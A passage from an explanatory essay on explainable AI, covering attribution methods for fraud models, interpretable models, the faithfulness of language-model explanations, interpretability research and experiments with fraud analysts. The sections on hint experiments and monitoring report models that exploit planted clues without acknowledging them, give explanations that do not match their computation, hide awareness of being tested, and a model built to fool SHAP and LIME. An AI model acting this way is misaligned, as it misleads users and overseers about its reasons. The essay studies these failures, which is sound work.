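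Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. The customer with the new phone could at least reply that the phone is hers. But finding the "smallest change" requires a way to measure size, and there is no obvious way to compare a difference of 100 euros with a different phone. The paper leaves the measure open and suggests giving several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. In fraud detection, advice such as "use a phone we know" could also help a thief.

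### A theorem about what shares can tell anyone

The rival bank is a small instance of a general result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, studied feature attribution, the family of methods that gives each input a share of the output. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The shares always add up to the score minus the average baseline score.
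- If a model just adds up separate effects, one per feature, each feature's share depends only on its own effect.
- The features can vary continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of the case that the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined together, as ordinary neural networks can be.

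SHAP meets the first two conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. Under these conditions, no rule for reading a feature's share can guarantee better results than guessing when predicting whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the score. If a rule is guaranteed to be right at least 70% of the time for models whose score rises, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 30% of the time for models whose score falls.

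The proof shows that a flexible enough model can combine any behaviour near the case with any share, because its values further away can be adjusted to produce that share. The same share is therefore compatible with a rising score, a falling one or no change. Yet people do infer a feature's effect from its share. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

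The guarantee concerns the worst case over all models in the family. The theorem shows that the shares alone can't establish that SHAP describes a particular bank's model correctly, but it doesn't prove that SHAP misdescribes that model. One exception to the theorem is a model that just adds up its inputs, like the first invented bank's one-line formula. Most attribution methods recover the behaviour of such a model correctly.

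To test whether the problem described by the theorem occurs in real models, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For sampled cases, they asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the correct answers by changing the feature slightly and measuring the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only inputs near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. These experiments are probably more worrying than the theorem for anyone running a fraud system, although they used neural networks and many fraud systems use tree-based models.

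They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features and catch more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in a feature moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. A bank can easily run its own model 20,000 times, but a customer can't, and an outside auditor often can't either.

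*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that shares for single features can fail even on very simple functions if just one group of features is correlated. It also has a positive result for shares assigned to groups of features. The blocked payment could similarly be explained by assigning 0.08 to the amount, 0.04 to the device and 0.46 to the combination, which describes what happened much better. But 300 features make 44,850 pairs, and somebody has to decide which to mention.

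### Many models fit the same past

Suppose almost every fraud in a bank's records came from a new device and went to a new payee. One model learns to flag new devices, and another learns to flag new payees. They classify nearly all past payments the same way and are equally accurate. Then a customer pays her usual landlord from a new phone, and only the first model blocks the payment. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. It occurs because the data are finite and can't single out one model.

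This undermines a common way of examining systems from outside. If investigators can't query a company's model, they collect its outputs, train a stand-in to imitate them, and explain the stand-in. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, repeated an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news organisation The Markup. They trained five stand-ins on the same scraped listings, with accuracies between 69% and 72%. In The Markup's version, SHAP ranked "the brand is Amazon's own" as the most important feature, followed by product reviews. In an equally accurate version with default settings, the importances differed. Amazon could dismiss either result as an accident of the stand-in, and could also object that every stand-in was wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

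Rawal and colleagues, who include all three proposers of counterfactual explanations, offer their own method as the solution. It measures how much knowing a feature's value improves a guess about the system's output, so it needs only recorded inputs and outputs. Applied to Amazon, it again ranked whether a product is an Amazon brand as the top feature, but it also picked out whether Amazon itself sells the product, which the stand-ins had missed. This gives a competition regulator a useful lead, but it isn't evidence that the recommender uses either feature, because a feature can predict an output well merely by correlating with one that the system does use.

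They also tested models built to deceive SHAP and LIME, which query a model with artificial inputs. A dishonest operator can build a model that detects such inputs and scores them by a harmless feature, while scoring real people by race or gender. In ten experiments with these models, SHAP and LIME ranked the sensitive feature first no more than 5% of the time, with one exception. The new method did so more than 89% of the time in every experiment.

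Whether an explanation is wrong depends on what the reader wants to know. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can all give importance to a variable with no statistical link to the outcome. For example, a fraud model might compare each amount with the shop's typical price. The typical price alone has no statistical link to fraud, but the model uses it, so an explanation of the model should give it some importance. An analyst who took that importance as a clue about fraud would be wrong.

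### Disagreement, and explanations put to the test

LIME and SHAP gave different numbers for the blocked payment because they weight the four versions differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that 84% of the practitioners they interviewed had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. They called for better ways to tell a reliable explanation from an unreliable one. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a different approach, training models so that the explanation methods agree more often. However, two methods that overlook the same thing can agree and both be wrong.

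Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use a more demanding test, based on the idea that a true account of a model should contain enough information to reproduce its scores. They averaged the shares each method assigned to a feature into one curve, added up the curves without further fitting, and compared the result with the model on unseen data. Across 13 datasets and four types of black box, SHAP's curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the model's predictions and LIME's 54%. LIME's figure rose to 76% after rescaling, so its curves are roughly the right shape but wrongly scaled.

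This need not contradict SHAP's near-chance results in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, because the two tests measure different things. Curves averaged over many cases can predict well across a whole dataset even if the shares for individual cases are poor guides to what would happen if one fact changed. The curves may be enough for a model's developer, but the cardholder wants to know about her own payment.

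The same researchers also damaged explanations on purpose, by adding noise or shuffling the values, and checked whether common quality measures detected the damage. Two measures that reward short, concentrated explanations scored the intact version higher only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance. Noise tends to inflate one feature at random, which makes an explanation look more concentrated. Finding out whether a sound explanation helps a fraud analyst requires experiments with people.

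### Rudin's argument for models that people can read

Because of problems like these, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that where decisions deeply affect people's lives, organisations should stop explaining black boxes and switch to interpretable models.

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead and would not need the black box. So every explanation is wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%. Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well can give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica imitated it with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended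 on race. But COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

This objection applies to stand-in models and summaries. It is weaker against a counterfactual, which describes very little of the model's behavior but is exactly true of it, as anyone with access to the model can confirm. Rudin has other objections to counterfactuals, including that the smallest change that would alter the result may differ from one person to the next.

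She adds that a correct explanation may still leave out too much. Heat maps that highlight the important part of a photograph can look almost identical for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", because they show which part of the image a network uses but not how it uses it. A judge who can't see inside COMPAS may not realise that its score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and so may not allow for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

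The case for giving up black boxes depends heavily on Rudin's claim that they usually aren't much more accurate than interpretable models when the data is structured and has meaningful features, such as age, debts or the number of late payments. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS. They predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations attached. A team that included Rudin entered an interpretable model instead, lost no accuracy and won a prize. The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than the competition, because Rudin herself says COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model and would be readable if its owner published it.

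She uses the Rashomon effect to explain why we should expect readable models to exist. If the data allow a large and varied set of accurate models, that set probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture about typical datasets, and finding the simple model can be a hard computing problem.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on the organisation deploying the black box, and predicts that such a rule would leave very few black boxes in high-stakes use. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model would have been.

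### What readable models cost, and where there are none

Selbæk and Hammer's test also measured the loss of accuracy, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a fraud, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Interpretable model, one curve per feature | 0.900 |
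| Predictor built from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Simple linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor built from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

Out of 1,000 random pairs, the black boxes would order 17 more correctly than the interpretable model. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results count somewhat against Rudin, because an organisation can keep the black box's accuracy and still show people nearly everything the interpretable model would have shown. They add that the results aren't conclusive, since auditing and contesting decisions involve more than fidelity. Rudin could also reply that the comparison used fixed datasets. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, while being able to read the results let the team correct the data and improve the predictions much more.

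None of those datasets concerned payments. On the card data, Psychoula and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.709 for boosted trees, 0.706 for a single decision tree and 0.533 for logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the first invented bank's. The single tree's result gives Rudin's position some support, provided the tree is small enough to read. But the study used only 24 of the 433 available features, chosen because their meaning was at least partly known, so it can't show what a bank would lose by giving up a model that uses them all. AUC also averages over every possible threshold, whereas a bank would need to know how many more legitimate payments a simpler model would refuse at the threshold the bank uses. Rudin's milder rule could require the bank to measure this.

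One part of Rudin's argument is weaker for fraud detection. Critics say that readable models are easier to game, and she answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, as when someone raises a credit score by becoming more creditworthy. A thief, by contrast, can lower a fraud score by keeping each purchase under a limit, without becoming more honest. However, a bank can use a readable model without publishing it. Readable models can also be unfair. Amsterdam's interpretable welfare-fraud model treated some groups worse than others.

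The accuracy claim doesn't apply to video and text, because pixels and words aren't meaningful features in Rudin's sense and no readable model comes close to the accuracy of neural networks. X's feed no longer has hand-designed features either. However, Rudin's rule was never meant to cover the choice of the next video. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counts online advertising among the low-stakes uses for which the field developed its methods, and calls for different treatment only where a single error could be too many.

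Rudin's partial answer for images is to use networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. A person can see which parts matched, but what counts as similar still depends on a learned calculation.

Chatbots are a harder case because they do give advice about medicines, benefits and legal problems. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but thinks her remedy no longer works for language: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes letting the language model read the documents and leaving the reasoning to a separate, readable network of probabilities that experts have drawn up in advance. For a benefit claim, that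 network would always include employment, income, residency and contributions. The language model would still have to turn a claimant's words into values for those variables, a step Leonelli describes as unsolved.

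## Explanations of language models: self-reports and looking inside

No readable model can yet replace a chatbot, but users can at least ask a chatbot for its reasons. Suppose the person with the two medicines mentions that their pharmacist thought the combination was fine, and the chatbot answers that it is safe. When the person asks why, the chatbot explains how the body breaks down each drug. This explanation may be accurate and still omit the pharmacist's opinion, even if the chatbot would have answered differently without it.

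When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates its explanation one token at a time, just as it generated the answer. A likely continuation is the kind of reason people usually give for such an answer. The raters whose scores guide further training can't see the calculation behind the answer, so they can't reward an explanation for describing it correctly.

A model's report of how it reached an answer could still be accurate. When a transformer processes a new question, it can use numbers it calculated for earlier parts of the conversation, and these may contain traces of how it reached the answer. Researchers have to test whether the model's reply uses those traces. They want to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, rather than how convincing it sounds.

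Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is more likely to be faithful than a reason the model gives afterwards, because it becomes part of the input for the answer. But it can still omit something that influenced the answer.

### The hint experiments

To detect such omissions, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask again with a clue that points to C, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the clue is probably the reason, since nothing else in the question changed. The researchers then check the model's written reasoning for an acknowledgement that the clue influenced the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning includes this acknowledgement.

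Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They planted answers suggested by supposed experts, or worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that these features systematically swayed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their explanations.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two models that had, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six types of clue, including a suggestion from somebody else, a visual mark beside one option, an answer placed in the question's metadata, and an answer that the prompt described as improperly obtained. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful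 reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence of its honesty. Chen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding only its final answer, in a setting where following the clues earned rewards. The model learned to exploit the clues but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Both models are now old, and two is a small sample. Young tested 12 models with downloadable parameters on the same six types of clue, using 498 exam questions. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The developer and the training method predicted the rate better than the model's size did. Models acknowledged a suggestion from somebody else in 53.9% of cases, and a clue that appealed to consistency in only 35.5%. The remark about the pharmacist is a suggestion from somebody else, so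 the user with the two medicines could not rely on a model to acknowledge its influence.

What the user sees is probably worse than these rates suggest. Many chatbots hide the reasoning or show only a summary of it, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a clue had changed the result:

| Clue mentioned in the reasoning | Clue mentioned in the visible answer | Share of cases |
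|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

When the reasoning mentioned the clue, the answer left it out nearly two times in three. Developers train models to give direct answers, and an answer that omits most of the reasoning will usually omit the clue too. The gap therefore doesn't establish Young's suggestion, based on a similar finding, that models recognise the clue's influence internally and systematically suppress it in their output. The comparison also relied on keywords, so a model that mentioned the professor only to dismiss the professor's opinion would count as having mentioned the clue.

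Researchers have no settled way to decide what counts as admitting an influence. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates of admission differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On clues that suggested an answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (a score of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore come from the classification method, but the range across models, from 40% to 90%, is too wide for the method to explain fully.

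The test also measures only whether a model mentions the clues that researchers planted. A model that mentioned every clue would score 100% but might still leave out other influences that nobody had tested. The content of a clue can also affect how often models mention it. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful clues in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

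A chain of thought can affect a model's answer even when the model's later account of that answer is wrong. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers insert a sentence into the model's reasoning, telling it to leave an expected item out of its answer. One such sentence gives hatred of humans as the reason to avoid naming Einstein, and a milder version says that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The inserted reasons affected the answers, but the models' later accounts didn't mention them.

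Developers therefore still find it useful to read the reasoning. Baker and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, argue that it can help a monitor catch misbehaviour even if it is an incomplete record of the computation. A company checking a million conversations for signs of cheating can tolerate many omissions, but a user who wants to know why they got one answer can't tell whether the reasoning shown for it left something out.

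### How a model added 36 and 59

In the hint experiments, researchers infer what influenced an answer by changing the question. They can also look at the calculation inside the model, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024.

Much of a transformer's calculation happens in neurons, units that each output one number, called an activation, for each token. Lindsey and colleagues considered neurons hard to interpret because a typical one seemed to respond to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons using 30 million replacement units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable theme, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". To diagram the main steps leading to a particular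 answer, the researchers traced which features influenced which others, deleted the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

In their introductory example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The diagram also shows a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Since the diagram describes the imitation, the researchers checked it against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

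They also gave the model the sum 36 + 59, to which it correctly answered 95. Children learn to add the last digits first, write down 5 and carry 1 to the tens. The model's features worked along two routes at once:

1. On one route, features that respond to the rough size of the two numbers activated features for a total of around 92.
2. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated features for a total ending in 5. This works like a memorised table of single-digit sums.
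3. Later features combined the two results. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had used the school method, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the diagram shows no such procedure. Nothing in training forced the model's explanation to match its internal calculation. In a plain-language summary of the research, Anthropic suggested that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them internally.

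Someone who saw only the answer and the explanation would have no reason to doubt either, because both are correct arithmetic. The model did not necessarily lie in any ordinary sense. If it had first written out the sum digit by digit, the carried 1 would have been in its input, and the school method would have described much more accurately how it got 95.

### What the diagrams leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from their method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they say that even in those they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. That success rate is impressive for such a new method, but too low for a service that provides explanations to customers.

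Some of the omissions are built into the method. The replacement features never reproduce the original activations exactly, so every diagram includes "error nodes" for what the features fail to capture, and nobody can interpret these nodes. The method also takes as given the patterns of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. A diagram can therefore show what the model did with information from the word "pharmacist", but not why the model attended to that word rather than the next one.

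A feature's label can also mislead. Researchers usually name a feature after the passages that activate it most strongly. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model the colour of grass and found two active features that both appeared to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect on it. The second feature related to the number codes web designers use for colours. When they asked the model for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

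Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of similar-looking features, each with one feature that affected the answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given the passages that activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the later features each one influenced and the output words it promoted. These results are preliminary, but they are a good reason to distrust any diagram whose labels nobody has tested by intervening in the model, and explanations that divide a fraud score into shares have the same weakness.

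A more ambitious approach would read the connections between features directly, as a programmer reads code, to explain the model's behavior on every input, not just individual answers. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* why this is difficult even if the features are clear. A network has to pass all its features through a limited number of channels, so unrelated features end up with strong connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of connected features were never active together across millions of tokens, yet someone reading the model this way would mistake these connections for working parts of it.

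### Can a model report its own internal state?

The model's self-report failed in the addition example, but that doesn't settle whether models can ever observe what happens inside them. A proper test requires an internal state that researchers know because they created it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025, used this design and found evidence that models can introspect to some degree.

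The researchers first recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, for example by comparing a text in capital letters with the same text in lower case. They then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Sometimes the model reported one and named the concept before its own text contained any clue to what the concept was. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time.

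In another test, the researchers put an out-of-place word into the model's previous answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. If the researchers had also inserted the matching concept into the activations from before the word, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a false reason for it. The reply therefore depended on an earlier internal state, which supports the idea that traces of a past calculation remain available.

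An ability that works one time in five, under conditions that researchers have tuned, is scientifically interesting but a poor basis for trusting a chatbot's statements about itself. Users may do better to ask for its confidence in an answer. Young notes that Kadavath and colleagues found that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. A stated confidence doesn't explain the answer, but anyone with a set of questions and the right answers can check how often it is justified.

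### The dispute over neurons

Lindsey and colleagues built their 30 million features because they thought individual neurons were too muddled to study. Several groups challenged this in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that tracing an answer through the original neurons takes no more units than tracing it through artificial features. If they are right, researchers may not need an imitation of the model, which introduces its own errors.

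The challenge reached a wide audience in October 2026 with Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Nick Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, and earlier helped produce some of the evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape shared by both. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI interpreted about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

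Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. For example, he describes a neuron that began by detecting the letter sequence "iy", grew to detect "diy" and finally detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. He treats this as one job that branched out, but a sceptic could call it two.

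Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does in a newer Qwen model. A second model, given only a description, could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random passage with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text will rarely activate a neuron for ships, for example. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also concede that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

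Support also came from Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the output instead of only what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which have some recognisable connection to that fact.

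Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

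Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right because they measure different things. People may be able to identify what most neurons do, even though almost nobody knows how millions of them together produce a particular answer. The same goes for fraud models built from hundreds of small decision trees.

### From full explanation to monitoring

By the end of 2026, two of the largest interpretability teams had given up full explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It had aimed to reverse-engineer models completely, and now prefers to pick practical safety problems and measure progress on them. The team had already published negative results on how well artificial features like those described above help with practical tasks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, gave an influential example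 in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*: Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later, turning from a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the rates from the hint experiments will matter less, because there will be less written reasoning to check.

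Some promising new tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The other recreates the list from the description alone. Both are trained to make the recreated list close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activations. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated, although its output never mentioned this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

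This check is stricter than any applied to a chatbot's own explanation. It still doesn't guarantee faithfulness, which training doesn't explicitly reward, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. Two copies of one model could come to use wording that carries information between them but means something different to a human reader. A description might also contain a false detail that doesn't harm the reconstruction. The description is still generated text, although the model that writes it receives the activations as input.

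Lindsey says tools that translate activity into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in everyday use, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Monitors are closer to an audit than to an explanation. They search many conversations for signs of trouble, and a developer can measure how many known problems they find, but they don't give the person who asked about the two medicines a reason for the model's answer.

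### Not explained yet, or too long to explain

Optimists expect the gaps to close. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which compares the goal to a brain scan that would reveal lying, attempts to gain power and other faults in a model. Amodei strongly expected researchers to have such a scan within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. That year is now weeks away, and the company's monitors are in use but not yet dependable. Finding faults may not require a complete account of the model, however, so Lindsey's change of priorities could be a sensible way to pursue Amodei's goal.

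Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone can reduce a system as complex as a large model to mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand, and they point out that years of attempts have produced few practical tools. They would rather study large-scale patterns in a model's activity than its smallest parts, much as meteorologists forecast weather without following each molecule. *Reverse engineering*, an overview of the field that lists their essay among the critiques, estimates that 100 to 200 people still work full time on studying models' internal mechanisms.

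Evidence that neurons are readable answers only part of this objection. Some of a model's behaviour is unexplained because nobody has yet identified the parts or tested what they do, and better tools can fix that. But even a complete and correct explanation may be too long for anyone to use. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous research group, reports measurements relevant to that length. The group switched off the weakest neurons in 23 models until the predictions became slightly worse, using the same tolerance as Goodfire. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

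If every one of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description, reading them at one per second would take more than three days without sleep for a single token, and the answer about the medicines might run to two hundred tokens. The list would be this long even if Cammarata were entirely right about neurons. An explanation may need far fewer descriptions, since many of the neurons presumably handle grammar and other routine matters unrelated to why the model wrote "safe". The model's route from Dallas to Austin, for example, fits in a sentence. But a person or program has to decide what to leave out, and the shorter version can then be wrong in the same ways as a fraud explanation.

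An explanation of a single answer can be useful even if it leaves out most of the model's calculation. If the remark about the pharmacist changed the answer, that is what the user most needs to know, and they can test it without looking inside the model. They can ask the question several times in new conversations, with and without the remark, and compare the answers. But they would first have to suspect the remark, and the chatbot's explanation gave them no reason to.

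## Experiments with people who are given explanations

A faithful explanation may still not help the person who reads it. Fraud detection is a good place to test whether it does, because some people read explanations of model scores as part of their job. Two experiments, in 2021 and 2022, used the same online merchant and the same three professional fraud analysts but reached different conclusions.

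The merchant's model gave each payment a score from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approved payments that scored below 500 (82.1% of the total) and refused those above 617 (3.2%). The analysts reviewed the payments in between, plus some that the merchant's own rules flagged. They therefore saw mostly payments whose scores did not clearly indicate whether they were fraudulent. For each payment, they could see the addresses, items ordered, device and card history.

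### Two experiments at one merchant

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts 1,300 real payments from this middle band. The analysts at first saw only the details of each payment, then also the model's score, and in the last stage the score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that had affected the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method made for models built from decision trees.

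| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

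The analysts were slowest but most accurate without the model's help. With the score alone, they did about as well as random guessing on a sample the researchers had chosen so that half the payments were fraudulent. Adding an explanation recovered between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy. However, none of the three explanation methods beat the score alone by a statistically significant margin, so the gains could be due to chance.

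The methods also produced different explanations for the same payments. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their listed features. One feature appeared in almost 90% of LIME's explanations, which may be why the analysts liked LIME least.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, including Jesus, considered this test too unlike the analysts' real work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), they repeated it with the normal fraud rate for reviewed payments, 15%, and let the analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they usually could. Each of the seven arms used 500 payments. In two arms the explanations were fake. One set listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp or whether the amount contained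 a 4.

They also stopped using accuracy as the main measure. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the real analysts managed in any arm. The researchers instead estimated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the merchant:

lost revenue = (0.8 × value of honest payments refused + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

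The 4 is the payment itself plus three times its value in later purchases by the same customer. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the later purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). The 3 is a penalty for missed fraud that the researchers set after talking to the analysts. A missed fraud therefore costs almost four times as much as refusing an honest payment of the same size. If fraudulent and honest payments are about the same size, approving everything would lose roughly 13% of the possible revenue.

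| What the analysts saw | Lost revenue | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
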